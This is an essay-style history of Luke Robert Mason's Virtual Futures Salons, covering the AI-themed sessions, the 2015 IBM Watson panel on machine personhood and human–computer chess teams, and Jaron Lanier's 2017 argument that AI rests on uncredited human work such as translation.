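# Luke Robert Mason's Virtual Futures Salons on Machine Intelligence: Guests and Debates

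## The salons and their sessions on machine intelligence

The Virtual Futures Salons were public talks and panels on technology that Luke Robert Mason directed between 2012 and 2019, most of them in London. The series grew out of three conferences at the University of Warwick in the 1990s. Artists, philosophers, engineers and novelists spoke on subjects ranging from virtual reality and implants to ageing and surveillance. Just over a quarter of the evenings dealt, at least in part, with artificial intelligence (AI), algorithms or robots. Their guests included Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist often credited with the term "virtual reality"; Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who funds research on threats to humanity's survival; and Martine Rothblatt, a chief executive who has written a book on the rights of software that people take to be conscious.

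### The Warwick conferences and their revival

Three Warwick postgraduates, Eric Cassidy, Dan O'Hara and Otto Imken, organised the first Virtual Futures conference in May 1994. According to Virtual Futures, about 300 people came, and a techno club night helped pay for it. The official theme in 1995 was the philosophy of the French thinkers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, though Durham (1995), in *Cyber seers*, a report for *Times Higher Education*, doubted that everyone present had heard of them. People also came for the party, and to see the Australian performance artist Stelarc let a muscle stimulator give his left arm 50-volt shocks. Durham put the attendance at 540. Virtual Futures' *Conferences* page later gave it as more than 800 and, further down, as just under a thousand in the hall on the Saturday evening. By the third conference, in 1996, the founders had left Warwick and the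 theorist Sadie Plant had taken over.

Virtual Futures now writes that outsiders often portrayed these events as "technopositivist festivals of accelerationism towards a posthuman future". Accelerationism is the view that people should speed up technological and economic change instead of resisting it. "Posthuman" describes a being or a future that no longer fits the old idea of the human because technology has changed humans so much. The organisation says the events had a more sober purpose, which was to find a way for several disciplines to confront together what technology was doing to rich societies. Mason opened salons with a version of the same passage, and his speeches introducing two guests in 2017 are nearly identical.

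Reports from the time support about half of this. Durham met believers such as Alexander Chislenko, a member of the Extropians, who expected life to evolve beyond humanity and spread past the solar system. Durham also met people who pictured a future in which machines record everything anyone does. When asked whether attendees were excited or anxious, Cassidy answered "Both." A magazine report, Internet and Comms Today's *Virtual Futures ’95* (1995), liked the lack of hard sell but complained of a fair amount of humbug. So critics did attend, but it is harder to say whether criticism was the purpose, because Durham thought that nobody at the conference could explain what had drawn them together.

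Mason was a Warwick student when he revived the conference for a weekend in June 2011. O'Hara (2011) reported in *Virtual Futures returns* that Mason was writing a research thesis on the conference's influence. O'Hara was flattered and alarmed to find his own activities of fifteen years earlier under study. A university research grant supported the revival, and the partners included Humanity+ UK, which promotes using technology to extend human abilities. Not all the speakers were enthusiasts. The critic Mark Fisher argued that technological upgrades had replaced cultural development. In its report on the grant, Virtual Futures promised a series of seminars for 2012 and 2013, and the salons seem to be the result of that plan.

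Mason came to AI chiefly as an event producer and interviewer. A 2011 biography in the archives of ISEA, an electronic art festival, describes him as a researcher, filmmaker and digital media artist who was about to join a software company as research director. Cybersalon, a London organiser of events on digital culture, says he and O'Hara also consulted for companies on the social effects of their products. According to Unnecessary Research's *Luke Robert Mason*, he later presented *Science Nonfiction*, a web documentary series for which he visited technology companies across the United States.

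### The first salon

The series began on 24 October 2012 with "Semi-Artificial Imagination", held in the Trove Gallery, a disused warehouse in central Birmingham. Most of the programme was art: a film, a sculpture in magnetic fluid, and a piece of storytelling by the science-fiction writer Pat Cadigan. Two talks were about machine intelligence, and O'Hara, who gave one of them, summarised both in Virtual Futures' *Semi-Artificial Imagination*.

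John Pickering, a cognitive scientist at Warwick, spoke about the limits of AI in military and other robots. He also discussed how people's mental habits lead them to sympathise with machines, and O'Hara credited him with bringing some historical rigour to the "current drone-delirium". O'Hara's own talk went from maps and wiring diagrams to the dangers of animism, the belief that objects have spirits, and anthropomorphism, the ascribing of human feelings, intentions or understanding to something that may not have them. An installation behind the audience illustrated this tendency, since its mouth moved as though it were echoing the speakers. O'Hara's summary gives the topics of the two talks but little of the reasoning, so Pickering's argument for the limits of AI is unknown.

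Both subjects came up again. O'Hara sat on three later panels about machines. After the one on weapons, he wrote in *'Killer Robots'* that he had been doing public events on that subject for 23 years, since the first Warwick conference.

### What the sessions covered

One evening followed in 2013 and none in 2014. The regular series began in 2015 with three events and peaked at nineteen in 2017. *Salons*, Virtual Futures' own list, has 48 entries. One entry repeats the description of another evening, apparently by mistake, and probably refers to a talk by the writer Andrew Keen. Thirteen of the 48 (27 per cent) concern AI, algorithms or robots, not counting the Birmingham evening. These technologies are the main subject of seven.

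The earliest of the seven took place in August 2015 at the New York offices of IBM Watson. Watson, IBM's question-answering system, won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and IBM later sold it as a set of business services. In the transcript of Virtual Futures' *Virtually Human*, Michael Karasick, an IBM vice-president, explained how it worked. His colleagues had trained the system on Wikipedia and many other documents. Given a question, it applied hundreds of different scoring functions to possible answers, combined the scores and ranked the answers. It also estimated how likely each answer was to be right, which IBM called Watson's "confidence".

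The panel discussed this kind of system alongside two other ideas, intelligence augmentation and mind clones. Intelligence augmentation means tools that extend human thinking without replacing it. A mind clone, in Rothblatt's usage, is software that at least one person takes to have the same consciousness as a human they know. The best-known candidate for testing such a claim is the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A machine passes if a questioner cannot tell its answers from a human's.

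Two sessions in 2017 dealt with physical danger. Virtual Futures announced *Autonomous Killing Machines* as a panel on the humanitarian, social and legal problems of autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack. Tallinn's subject was existential risk, meaning a risk that could end humanity or permanently destroy its long-term prospects. One proposed route to such a disaster is an intelligence explosion, in which machines repeatedly design more capable successors until they far surpass human abilities.

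Three evenings were about sex robots, human-shaped machines used as sex objects or as substitutes for human partners. The seventh, with the literary scholar Ed Finn, was about algorithms, step-by-step procedures that a computer can carry out. Virtual Futures' *What Algorithms Want* promised a discussion of the gap between theoretical ideas and practical instructions.

The other six approached AI through a wider subject. The designer Adam Greenfield treated machine learning, in which software derives its rules from examples, as one of several technologies entering everyday life. The law professor Brett Frischmann asked whether people were coming to behave like simple machines, rather than whether machines would rebel, according to the announcement for Virtual Futures' *Re-Engineering Humanity*. Virtual Futures' *New Dark Age* challenged the belief that enough data and computation will make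 the world understandable. The computer scientist Edward A. Lee thought that trying to reproduce human cognition meant vastly underestimating what computers could do, at least according to the publicity for a different London talk that autumn, Second Home's *Plato & The Nerd*.

| Date | Venue | Guests | Subject | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 Aug 2015 | IBM Watson, New York | Martine Rothblatt, ethicist and chief executive; Steve Fuller, sociologist; Dan O'Hara, philosopher of technology; Michael Karasick, IBM | AI, intelligence augmentation and mind clones | Panel; moderator Douglas Rushkoff |
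| 3 Nov 2015 | Lights of Soho, London | Trudy Barber, media scholar; Kate Devlin, computer scientist; Ian Pearson, futurologist; Dan O'Hara | Sex robots | Panel; moderator Mason |
| 31 May 2017 | Science Museum, London | Mark Bishop, cognitive scientist; Jonathan Tepper, economist; Dan O'Hara | Autonomous weapons | Panel; moderator Mason |
| 5 July 2017 | LIBRARY London | Jaan Tallinn, investor | Existential risk, intelligence explosion | Interview by Mason |
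| 27 July 2017 | LIBRARY London | Adam Greenfield, designer and writer | Technologies of everyday life | Book interview by Mason |
| 2017 | Not listed | Edward A. Lee, computer scientist | Humans and technology as partners | Book interview |
| 14 Nov 2017 | LIBRARY London | Jaron Lanier, computer scientist | Virtual reality, the internet, AI | Book interview by Mason |
| 30 Nov 2017 | LIBRARY London | Ed Finn, literary scholar | Algorithms | Book interview by Mason |
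| 19 Mar 2018 | LIBRARY London | John Danaher, legal scholar | Ethics of sex with robots | Book interview by Devlin |
| 25 June 2018 | Ace Hotel Shoreditch, London | James Bridle, artist and writer | Limits of computational knowledge | Book interview by Sally Davies |
| 3 July 2018 | Looking Glass Cocktail Club, London | Brett Frischmann, law professor | Technology that makes people predictable | Book interview by Mason |
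| 17 Oct 2018 | LIBRARY London | Kate Devlin | Sex robots and companion robots | Book launch; interview by Barber |
| 25 June 2019 | Newspeak House, London | Aaron Bastani, journalist | Automation and the end of work | Book discussion with Richard Barbrook; moderator Mason |

Ten of the thirteen sessions took place between May 2017 and October 2018, and all thirteen took place before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. When the speakers talked about existing AI, they meant systems like Watson, recommendation software and early voice assistants.

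### How the format shaped disagreement

Ten of the evenings centred on one guest, and nine of those guests had a new book to discuss. The schedule for Lanier's evening, given in Cybersalon's *Virtual Futures Salon*, allowed an hour for the interview and half an hour for audience questions. A single guest has time to lay out a whole argument, unlike a panellist who shares ninety minutes with three others, but has no opponent to answer.

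On 5 July 2017, for example, Tallinn spoke at LIBRARY London about the intelligence explosion. Three weeks later, at the same venue, Greenfield advised against taking on faith either the promises of people with a financial stake in a technology or the forecasts of those "inclined towards the doomy end of the spectrum", according to the transcript of Virtual Futures' *Radical Technologies*. He named nobody, and neither man had to respond to the other. Making any connection between the two talks fell to Mason or regular audience members. Mason sometimes made such connections aloud, as when he told Greenfield's audience that the talk might continue a discussion from earlier salons with Rushkoff, a media theorist, and Barbrook, a political scientist who writes about the internet.

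The panels did not always include opposing speakers either. The 2015 evening on sex robots was prompted by the Campaign Against Sex Robots, but neither of the campaign's founders was on the panel, so Devlin, who opposed the campaign, had to explain its case. In 2018 she interviewed Danaher for Virtual Futures' *Robot Sex*, and Barber, her fellow panellist from 2015, interviewed her for Virtual Futures' *Turned On*. The IBM panel came closer to a confrontation, because Rushkoff began by questioning an IBM executive, in IBM's building, about the words the company used for its product.

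### Hosts, sponsors and the surviving record

The Warwick conferences had almost no corporate money. Imken told Durham that only book publishers had answered letters sent to about 50 companies, and that registrations supplied 90 per cent of the income. The salons found more partners. An art research centre and a Warwick theatre department supported the first one, and IBM provided both the room and a panellist in New York. The accountancy firm PwC supported Tallinn's evening, according to Virtual Futures' *Intelligence Explosion*, and Time Out's ticket page, *Intelligence Explosion*, shows that it sold out. Cybersalon was a partner for Lanier's evening. Newspeak House, which calls itself a college of political technologists, hosted Bastani, according to Virtual Futures' *Fully Automated Luxury Communism*.

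Bondara, which sponsored the sex-robot panel, had the closest tie to a speaker, since Pearson had written a report for the company. Mason mentioned this on stage, according to the transcript of Virtual Futures' *Fucking Machines*. Publishers stood to gain from evenings about their books, and the left-wing house Verso published three of the nine authors, Greenfield, Bridle and Bastani. That may be one reason critics of the technology industry are so well represented. The event pages list no publisher as a funder, and nothing in them suggests that a sponsor influenced what a guest said.

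Virtual Futures has published transcripts of at least four of the thirteen sessions: the IBM panel, the 2015 sex-robot panel, Greenfield and Lanier. Rushkoff's podcast, Team Human, also released an edited recording of the IBM panel in September 2017 as *EP. 53 IBM Watson “If I Only Had A Brain* (2017). For most of the others, the only written record is the advance announcement, which is evidence of what a guest planned to discuss but not of what the guest said.

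Bastani's evening in June 2019 is the latest on the list. Mason has since continued the long, single-guest interviews on his FUTURES Podcast and recorded some episodes before live audiences.

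## Could a machine be a person? The 2015 panel at IBM Watson

Douglas Rushkoff moderated this panel on 11 August 2015, with guests Martine Rothblatt, Steve Fuller, Dan O'Hara and IBM's Michael Karasick. Some of the guests had seen a demonstration of Watson beforehand. Mason organised the event but speaks only once in Virtual Futures' transcript, to compliment the audience and ask the next questioner to introduce herself, so the questions came from Rushkoff and the audience.

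None of the panelists thought Watson was conscious. They disagreed about who should decide when a machine counts as a person, and about whether the question was worth spending an evening discussing while companies were already using algorithms on the public.

### Watson's "confidence"

Rushkoff first asked what IBM meant when it said that Watson "reads books" or "has confidence." Karasick described the scoring system. Rushkoff objected to the word "has," arguing that a program can report how likely an answer is to be right without *having* anything. Karasick did not insist on either phrase. He said that Watson was a computer program with a lot of algorithms, "not magic," and that his colleagues judged it by precision (how many of its answers are right) and recall (how many of the right answers it finds).

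Rushkoff and Karasick agreed about the mechanism but differed about how to describe it in public. Rushkoff thought that IBM had carefully presented Watson as a character to make it less threatening, and that outsiders could not look past the character because the software was proprietary. Karasick answered that people anthropomorphise such systems anyway. He also mentioned a toy dinosaur that ran on Watson.

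Later in the evening Karasick made Rushkoff's case better than Rushkoff had. Cancer care was the first field IBM tried after the quiz show, and he felt the responsibility every day. He worried that people would ascribe intelligence or free will to these systems and forget that they were computers. His worry is a good reason to stop saying that Watson "has confidence", since a doctor could mistake a score for a colleague's conviction. The score is sound if it is well calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten of the answers rated at 90 per cent are right. In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a survey of chess research, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) similarly distinguish between today's language models expressing uncertainty in words and being calibrated.

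O'Hara found a precedent in Ramon Llull, a 13th-century mystical philosopher from Majorca. Llull's "thinking machine" was a set of concentric discs marked with words such as "wisdom" and "truth", which a user turned to produce a message. O'Hara took the story from the writer Jorge Luis Borges. In this telling, Llull's disciples knew the machine did not work, but they expected that combining its results repeatedly would cancel the errors until the word of God emerged. O'Hara thought neural networks, programs built from many simple connected units, rested on much the same hope.

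The comparison is partly right, because Watson did combine hundreds of unreliable scores. But IBM, unlike Llull's disciples, could check the result against questions with known answers and adjust the system when it failed.

O'Hara also held that the wish to make duplicates of people, with some transcendent quality, was an artistic endeavour and "profoundly not a scientific endeavour at all", and that talking about it in scientific terms caused confusion. The argument has some merit, since a convincing copy of a person need not explain how people work. It applies better to mind clones than to Watson, which Karasick said was never meant to duplicate anybody.

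### Mind clones, citizens and social agreement

Rothblatt presented her book as a thought experiment in ethics. If at least one person believes that some software has the feelings, thoughts and fears of a human being, what do other people owe it, and what does it owe them? Mind clones are the special case in which someone believes the software is a particular person, perhaps their mother or themselves.

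The main attraction of this approach is that it needs no theory of consciousness. People already settle their obligations to other minds without one. Rothblatt said that humans still disagree about what a dog is after perhaps 10,000 years of living with dogs, yet throwing one out of a car window is a felony in most American states. She expected arguments about conscious software to continue "until the end of time" and suggested ways to build a wider consensus in the meantime.

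Fuller wanted a test for citizenship. He said there was nothing strange about trying to build minds better than ours, since the ethics of Kant and Bentham already presupposed reasoners far more capable than ordinary people. If such beings arrived, he thought a sophisticated version of the Turing test, something like the long interrogations in the film *Blade Runner*, could show whether they were sufficiently like "one of us". His precedent was the struggle of women and ethnic minorities for citizenship, which had forced societies to define membership more abstractly and to stop expecting a particular kind of body. He saw no objection in principle to extending this process to machines.

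The precedent of women's suffrage is a strong warning against judging others by their bodies, but it is less useful as a guide to machines. Women who campaigned for the vote could speak for themselves, and nobody seriously doubted that they had experiences. People do dispute whether software has experiences, and a program trained on human writing might demand rights only because humans have so often written such demands.

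Both proposals ultimately depend on social agreement. Fuller thought the matter would be settled by "judgement calls" that won enough consensus to become normal. He applied the same reasoning to art when Carla Gannis, an artist in the audience, asked about machines that make it. He argued that if people treat something as art, it is art, regardless of what made it. Rushkoff answered that this depends on what art is for. A machine's picture may affect a viewer exactly as a painter's does, but it fails if the purpose of art is to connect human beings with each other. Fuller granted that this was a different issue.

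The same objection applies to persons. Agreement can settle a legal status, because a legal status consists of what people agree to recognise, but it cannot settle whether software feels anything. Changing the law would not stop a dog from being hurt either. Fuller himself said that people who live with machines gradually adjust their idea of the human to match, and that this could be how machines come to count as full agents. That is a reason to distrust the agreement, since people might reach it by lowering the standard, without any change in the machines.

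Researchers have since looked for evidence inside the systems. The best-known method comes from a 2023 report by Butlin, Long and colleagues, which *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) summarises and extends. They used several scientific theories of consciousness to derive 14 properties that an assessor can look for in a computer system. According to one theory, for example, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. The team concluded that no AI system of the time was conscious, but saw no obvious technical barriers to building one with these properties. *From cacophony to hierarchy* argues that the theories favour different properties because they describe the mind at different levels.

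This improves on a conversation test, which a machine can pass by imitation, but it depends on a contested assumption. According to *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026), the 2023 report adopted the working hypothesis that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness, whatever the material. But Rushby and Sanchez (2018), in *Technology and Consciousness*, a report on eight workshops, describe a family of theories in which consciousness depends on how the brain works physically, and not only on what it does. They also point out that using conscious robots for dirty and dangerous jobs could amount to slavery, while seeing consciousness where there is none could deprive society of useful machines.

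Rothblatt's question about obligations therefore still matters, even if her criterion looks too loose. *When Should We Protect AI?* addresses it by sorting the indicators into five dimensions that bear on welfare and attaching duties of protection to different levels of evidence. People would still have to agree on the levels, but these would be a better subject for debate than whether one user is convinced.

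### Machine rights and company power

Rushkoff grew impatient with the discussion. He said the panel was in effect discussing Watson's rights with no evidence that any machine would ever have experiences. He added that an algorithm could crash the stock market merely by following its instructions. He found it perverse to worry about whether a program would mind being switched off while large companies used it to extract value from everyone in the room.

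Fuller replied that this was a problem with capitalism, and Rushkoff answered, "Through artificial intelligence." Fuller accepted that and agreed that it was serious if firms profited from people's mouse clicks, but he insisted that the question of whether machines have agency would remain. He asked whether Rushkoff wanted to pull the plug. Rushkoff said that humans should intervene, and that he would pull it if there were no other way.

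Fuller was right that neither question answers the other. But Rushkoff's complaint was about attention, and the events of the evening only partly support it. During the tour, Fuller had asked whether people would be told how insurers were using Watson to assess them. He was told that this would vary between insurers and that IBM felt no particular obligation to set a standard. Karasick defended this on stage, saying he wanted a person, not Watson, to carry that responsibility. Rushkoff thought IBM could at least show the public which data counted against them, instead of advertising to insurers what Watson could find out.

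Rothblatt went further than either, borrowing the Canadian inventor Steve Mann's idea of "sousveillance", that anyone who is watched has the right to watch back. She compared systems like Watson to a microscope trained on the public, and said people should be able to see everything collected about them in a form they could understand. The two guests most willing to imagine machines as persons also argued for the rights of people dealing with the machines of 2015.

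A question about self-driving cars showed how hard it is to ensure that whoever makes a decision is also responsible for it. The question was whether a car should protect its passenger or ten people at a bus stop. Fuller guessed that owners would program the final settings, within legal limits, and would be responsible for the results. Karasick asked who would be at fault if the owner never changed the default, and Fuller conceded that this was a different matter. Fuller's solution treats the car as its owner's tool, but a car that had earned citizenship would presumably have to take some of the blame itself.

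The labels "optimist" and "critic" fit these speakers poorly. Rushkoff described a view he associated with the West Coast, in which the universe strives for complexity, machines are the next stage, and humans matter only as long as they keep the machines going. Rothblatt, the author of a book on digital immortality, called this view "totally hubristic". She said the plants outside and each individual person were purpose enough for the whole universe. Karasick, who worked for a company that sold computers, gave the plainest warning against treating them as minds.

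### The amateurs who won at chess

Rushkoff closed the evening by asking whether it was better to create smart machines or to make people smarter. Kevin Slavin, an audience member known for his work on trading algorithms, had raised a similar question earlier. He described a 2005 online "freestyle" chess tournament that let entrants bring any combination of people and computers. As Slavin told it, the best program beat the best human player, a middling grandmaster with a machine easily beat the best program, and two American amateurs with nine laptops beat everybody. He asked whether that approach would still work in five years, or whether humans contributed something that nobody could build into a machine.

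Slavin was right about the outline of the story but wrong about the hardware. The story comes from Kasparov's *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), in which the amateurs used three computers. Kasparov also writes that Hydra, a chess supercomputer, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. The winners were Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen of New Hampshire, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). They were rated 1685 and 1398, and some of their opponents were rated about 1,000 points higher. Without computers, a player that far behind would expect to score roughly three points in a thousand games. They won the final 2½–1½ against a grandmaster who also had computers and a strong human colleague.

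Their method was laborious. In ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005), they explained that they usually picked at most three candidate moves, divided the analysis between them and compared different programs' evaluations. In the deciding game of the final, Stephen had prepared a pawn advance that he had found in a correspondence game months before. Seven moves later, the pair rejected the move that almost every program ranked first because they thought another would make their opponent's plan more awkward. Kasparov concluded that weak players with a machine could beat strong players with a machine if the weak players had a better process.

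O'Hara replied to Slavin that people write separate rules for assisted and unassisted play, as they do in sport, so the issue was one of domains, not a threshold. Slavin said this did not answer his question. Mason then brought in the next speaker with his single remark, and the panel never returned to the question.

Ciancarini and Pareschi offer a way to make it precise. Let P(H) be the performance of the human alone, P(A) that of the AI alone and P(H+A) that of the two together. Then:

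- Augmentation = P(H+A) − P(H)
- Synergy = P(H+A) − max{P(H), P(A)}

Augmentation means that a person plays better with a computer's help than alone. Synergy is harder to achieve because the team must also beat the computer alone. A 2024 meta-analysis of human–AI experiments in many fields found augmentation on average, but no average advantage over the better partner alone.

Shoresh (2024) judges in *Modeling the Centaur* that the freestyle teams of 2005 to 2008 had synergy, since they outperformed both the best humans and the best machines. Their lead was not secure even in those years. In 2007 a 32-processor computer playing on its own came first in the main stage of one event (ChessBase, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, 2007). It finished only sixth in the final, which a husband-and-wife team won, according to Nickel (2007) in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle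 Tournament*.

A later analysis of the games, *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, used a stronger program to judge the moves. The teams chose that program's preferred move more often than computers of the same period did, and they produced 85 of the 100 best performances on that measure. Their average error was slightly worse than that of the computers, some of which had played with more time.

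In 2017, Kasparov told the economist Tyler Cowen that he still favoured the human-machine team, provided it had a good operator (chess24, 2017). But the same month he told O'Neill (2017), in *We don't need to lose out to machines, says the man who did*, that machines would "inevitably outstrip even human-plus-machine" at nearly any discrete task, including chess.

Correspondence chess, whose rules allow computers, suggests that he was right. When Edwards wrote *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), he had just become world champion with only two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from an opponent's clerical error. An earlier champion had twelve more wins than losses. Since programs based on neural networks took over, strong tournaments have regularly ended with every game drawn. These draws leave very little room for a human to add anything, though they don't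 prove that a human adds nothing, since all the players use computers.

To answer Slavin, it was a threshold. Cramton and Stephen won because the programs of 2005 had weaknesses that a patient amateur could learn. As those weaknesses disappear, a person who overrules the machine has fewer chances to improve its choice and just as many to make it worse. Ciancarini and Pareschi add that human skill may still matter in choosing the tools or setting the objective.

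### AI without a model of the brain

Conor Russomanno, co-founder of the brain-research company OpenBCI, asked whether anyone could create the ultimate AI without fully understanding human intelligence. Karasick, who found the question distracting, replied, "Yes, yes you can." Fuller agreed that AI did not need to copy the brain, but he thought the brain's energy efficiency was well worth studying. Rothblatt considered reverse-engineering the brain almost inevitable, though she did not say it was necessary. She wanted a label on any system that contained a copied part of the brain.

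Karasick's claim has held up. IBM's Deep Blue was an early sign of this. It disappointed researchers who had hoped for a machine with human intuition, because it won at chess, as Kasparov recalls, by evaluating 200 million positions a second. The large language models of 2025 and 2026 are a much broader test. Their developers borrowed the loose idea of a network of neurons, but needed enormous quantities of human writing to train the models. The models now write, program and reason, although nobody has worked out how a brain does these things. Karasick's answer also leaves the question of consciousness open, since a machine could match human abilities by other means and feel nothing.

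Watson did not lead this change. IBM sold much of its Watson health business to the investment firm Francisco Partners in 2022. In 2023 IBM revived the name as watsonx, a platform for building products on language models. These models work very differently from the quiz-show system that Karasick described.

### Undiscovered public knowledge

Fuller's most practical hope was that Watson could find connections among academic papers that nobody reads. Information scientists call such connections "undiscovered public knowledge". For example, one article may report that A affects B and another that B affects C, but no one has read both. Watson could already search for these links at a researcher's request. Fuller asked whether IBM could program it to search unprompted, with machines "on the lookout all the time". Karasick said he put similar questions about strategic thinking to his own team,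 who told him it was a pretty hard problem.

Fuller returned to the idea in *Thinking Through the Machine w/ Prof. Steve Fuller*, a FUTURES Podcast interview that Mason recorded before an audience at Warwick in November 2025 and that came out on 1 April 2026. Mason, whose doctoral research Fuller supervises, first asked whether AI could use aphorisms to create new knowledge. Fuller replied that it could probably shorten a 200-word thought to the length of a tweet. Mason then asked whether these tools could reveal the problems that people should be working on.

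Fuller said yes, but he then described a person asking a question and AI searching for the answer. He said that about 80 per cent of academic publications go more or less unread or uncited because careers depend on working in the same areas as everyone else. AI does not have this bias, he argued, and could in principle search the whole literature. He gave no example of a discovery made this way, and Mason did not ask for one.

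The account no longer included the spontaneity that Fuller wanted in 2015. This may matter less than it seems, since a researcher could tell a system once to keep searching and then leave it to run. The supposed lack of bias is more doubtful. A model that learns from the literature encounters popular ideas thousands of times in its training data and a neglected paper perhaps once, so it may well inherit the habits that Fuller hoped it would escape. He was more convincing when he said that its answers can surprise people because they come from people's own material, which they had never read properly.

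## AI as hidden human work: Jaron Lanier and other critics, questioned by Mason

Fuller remarked that AI's answers come from people's own material. Eight years earlier, Jaron Lanier had treated the same fact as a scandal. Lanier came to LIBRARY London on 14 November 2017 to discuss a new book about virtual reality, and spent most of the evening on that and on social media. His argument about AI takes up only a few minutes of the transcript, Virtual Futures' *Dawn of the New Everything* (2017).

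Lanier said technology companies take data from people and feed it to algorithms. Because the companies call the result "artificial intelligence", he argued, they have to keep up a fantasy that it is alive and independent. They then tell the people who supplied the data that they are no longer needed and that their only hope is a basic income, a regular payment from the state. Lanier called this "a very cruel, stupid, demeaning lie", because the algorithms would not work without those people.

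Lanier's main example was translation. Job prospects for translators between, say, English and German had shrunk drastically, he said, because software could now handle simple jobs such as memos. He liked the software and used it, though he did not want Bing to translate his book. But the software needed tens of millions of example phrases, and the people who wrote them did not know that anyone was taking them and got neither credit nor pay. He therefore called the result "a new, better channeling of what they do" rather than automation, and said the translators were "still the basis of everything".

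Lanier was right about where the software came from, but his conclusion that people would still be needed does not follow. A translator whose sentences a company used in 2010 helped to build its system, but the company already has those sentences and need not hire her again. People will still be needed only if the system keeps needing new human work, and that varies from task to task. A month before the salon, the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind had published AlphaGo Zero, a program that mastered the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games. Translation supports Lanier's case much better than Go, where the rules determine who has won. Only people can say whether a translation means what the original meant, and languages keep changing.

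### Translators since 2017

Translators are still needed, but many earn less. Google Translate alone now handles about a trillion words a month, according to *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* (Colliander, 2026). The best figures on how much of the work people still do come from China, where Peng Tianyang, who heads a translation school in Beijing, presented them at a book fair in June 2026. Companies use technology alone for nearly 30 per cent of translation jobs, and in about 40 per cent a person corrects a machine's draft, according to *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* (樊, 2026). So people still work on roughly seven jobs in ten.

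Peng also said that the industry's output shrank in 2025, although the statistics leave out technology companies that sell AI translation. About 6.87 million people in China work in translation, and the number is growing by 0.9 per cent a year. If both figures cover the same period, output per worker fell.

Four Chinese translators described what this is like in 虎嗅网's *AI翻译冲击下，翻译行业从业者面临生存困境与转型抉择* (2026). Written translation used to pay 350 to 500 yuan per thousand characters, at least at the upper end of the market, and now commonly pays 150 to 200 or less. Besides AI, the pandemic and the retreat of foreign companies from China took work from translators. One of the four, who runs a company specialising in medicine, can still charge 8,000 yuan for a day of interpreting, more than twice the 2017 rate. Beginners are worst off. They used to gain experience on cheap, simple jobs, the "stupid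 little translations" that Lanier was happy to leave to software, but clients now choose translators who already have years of experience.

Interpreters in the United States have had a similar experience. Thompson (2026) reported in *Interpreters Are Suffering Worse Working Conditions as Employers Integrate AI* that employees of LanguageLine Solutions still have their jobs but complain of heavier workloads, erratic schedules and burnout.

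Lanier's forecast that people would still be needed has therefore held up so far, but it was less comforting than he made it sound. A company can depend on translators as a group and still be able to replace any one of them. Better software may also make their contribution harder to see. The experts Colliander cites warn that the more natural a machine translation sounds, the harder it is to find the errors that matter. That makes a skilled checker more useful, but a client who sees only fluent text may wonder why one is needed.

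### Robot dogs

Eva Pascoe of Cybersalon asked the first audience question. She remembered that Lanier had taken a strong dislike to Aibo, Sony's robot dog, at an event years before, and Sony had just announced Aibo's return. Lanier said that all the dogs should be smashed. He said that anyone who believed in a robot dog also believed that people would be worthless and replaceable, which he called economic and ultimately spiritual suicide.

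His one exception was that he would not judge someone if the device made them happy and helped with their "very special issues or problems".

The exception is humane, but it weakens the argument for smashing the dogs. Lanier objected that a robot dog, though it takes nobody's job, teaches people to see a machine as an independent creature and so to forget the human work inside it. If a lonely owner can enjoy an Aibo without believing it is an independent creature, so can other owners. That belief causes the harm, and a clear account of how the toy works might correct it. Lanier made much the same point about virtual reality that evening when he said that a magician, unlike a charlatan, announces the trick.

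### Advertising as behaviour modification

Lanier thought the internet had gone wrong for a related reason. Its designers had left out any way to credit or pay people. In 1960, he said, Ted Nelson at Harvard had designed a digital network that made no copies. Users would always trace a work back to the original, so they would know its context and could pay whoever made it. But by the 1990s many people in computing believed everything online should be free. They even rejected a tiny postage charge on email, which would have made spam too expensive to send.

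Lanier thought advertising was the only business plan left to companies such as Google, which still had to make money. With online advertising, unlike a poster, a computer measures each person's reactions and uses them to choose what that person sees next. Lanier compared this to a Skinner box, a cage in which a psychologist trains an animal with rewards. He said this was no longer persuasion, and called the companies that did it "behavior modification" empires.

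He illustrated the process with Black Lives Matter, the American movement against police killings of black people. Its supporters post on social media, and the platform's algorithms sort them into groups and test how other people react to them. Posts that upset another group hold its attention, so the algorithms show that group whatever upsets it most. Advertisers or foreign governments can then buy access to the angry group cheaply. Lanier said all this could happen "without any evil genius directing" it. He concluded that the movement's online success was creating the backlash that would defeat it.

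Each step is plausible, but Lanier gave no measurement of the effect. Even if platforms strengthen a backlash, it may not always outweigh what a movement gains. Lanier himself credited Black Lives Matter with getting people to talk about an open secret, and he hoped the coming American elections would prove him partly wrong.

Lanier blamed only Google and Facebook among the giant companies. He exempted Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, which he said mainly sell goods and services. He worked for Microsoft, and neither he nor Mason mentioned this on stage.

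### Paying people for their data

Lanier proposed that Facebook start paying people who wrote popular posts, gradually introduce a very small charge for everyone who was not poor, and turn away customers who wanted to pay to manipulate users. He thought this might take five years. Regulators could perhaps force the change, but he preferred to cajole and shame the companies into it.

Paying for popular posts would not solve the problem he had just described, because posts that enrage people are often popular, and payment would give the people who write them a reason to write more. The plan's ban on paid influence, with users' fees replacing the lost income, is more promising.

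Mason then asked whether people could be paid through virtual reality for data about their bodies and brains. "I'd like it," Lanier said, and this led to the argument about AI and translators. He did not explain how payment would work for AI. It is much harder than paying the author of a post, because a translation system mixes millions of people's phrases and nothing links a sentence it produces to the people who made that sentence possible.

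The sums might also be small. Colliander cites an estimate that direct sales of machine translation, outside general AI subscriptions, came to $1.4 billion in 2025. If the sellers divided all of it among China's translators alone, each would receive about $200 a year. The true value is higher, because many people translate with general assistants such as ChatGPT, but the number of people with a claim is also higher.

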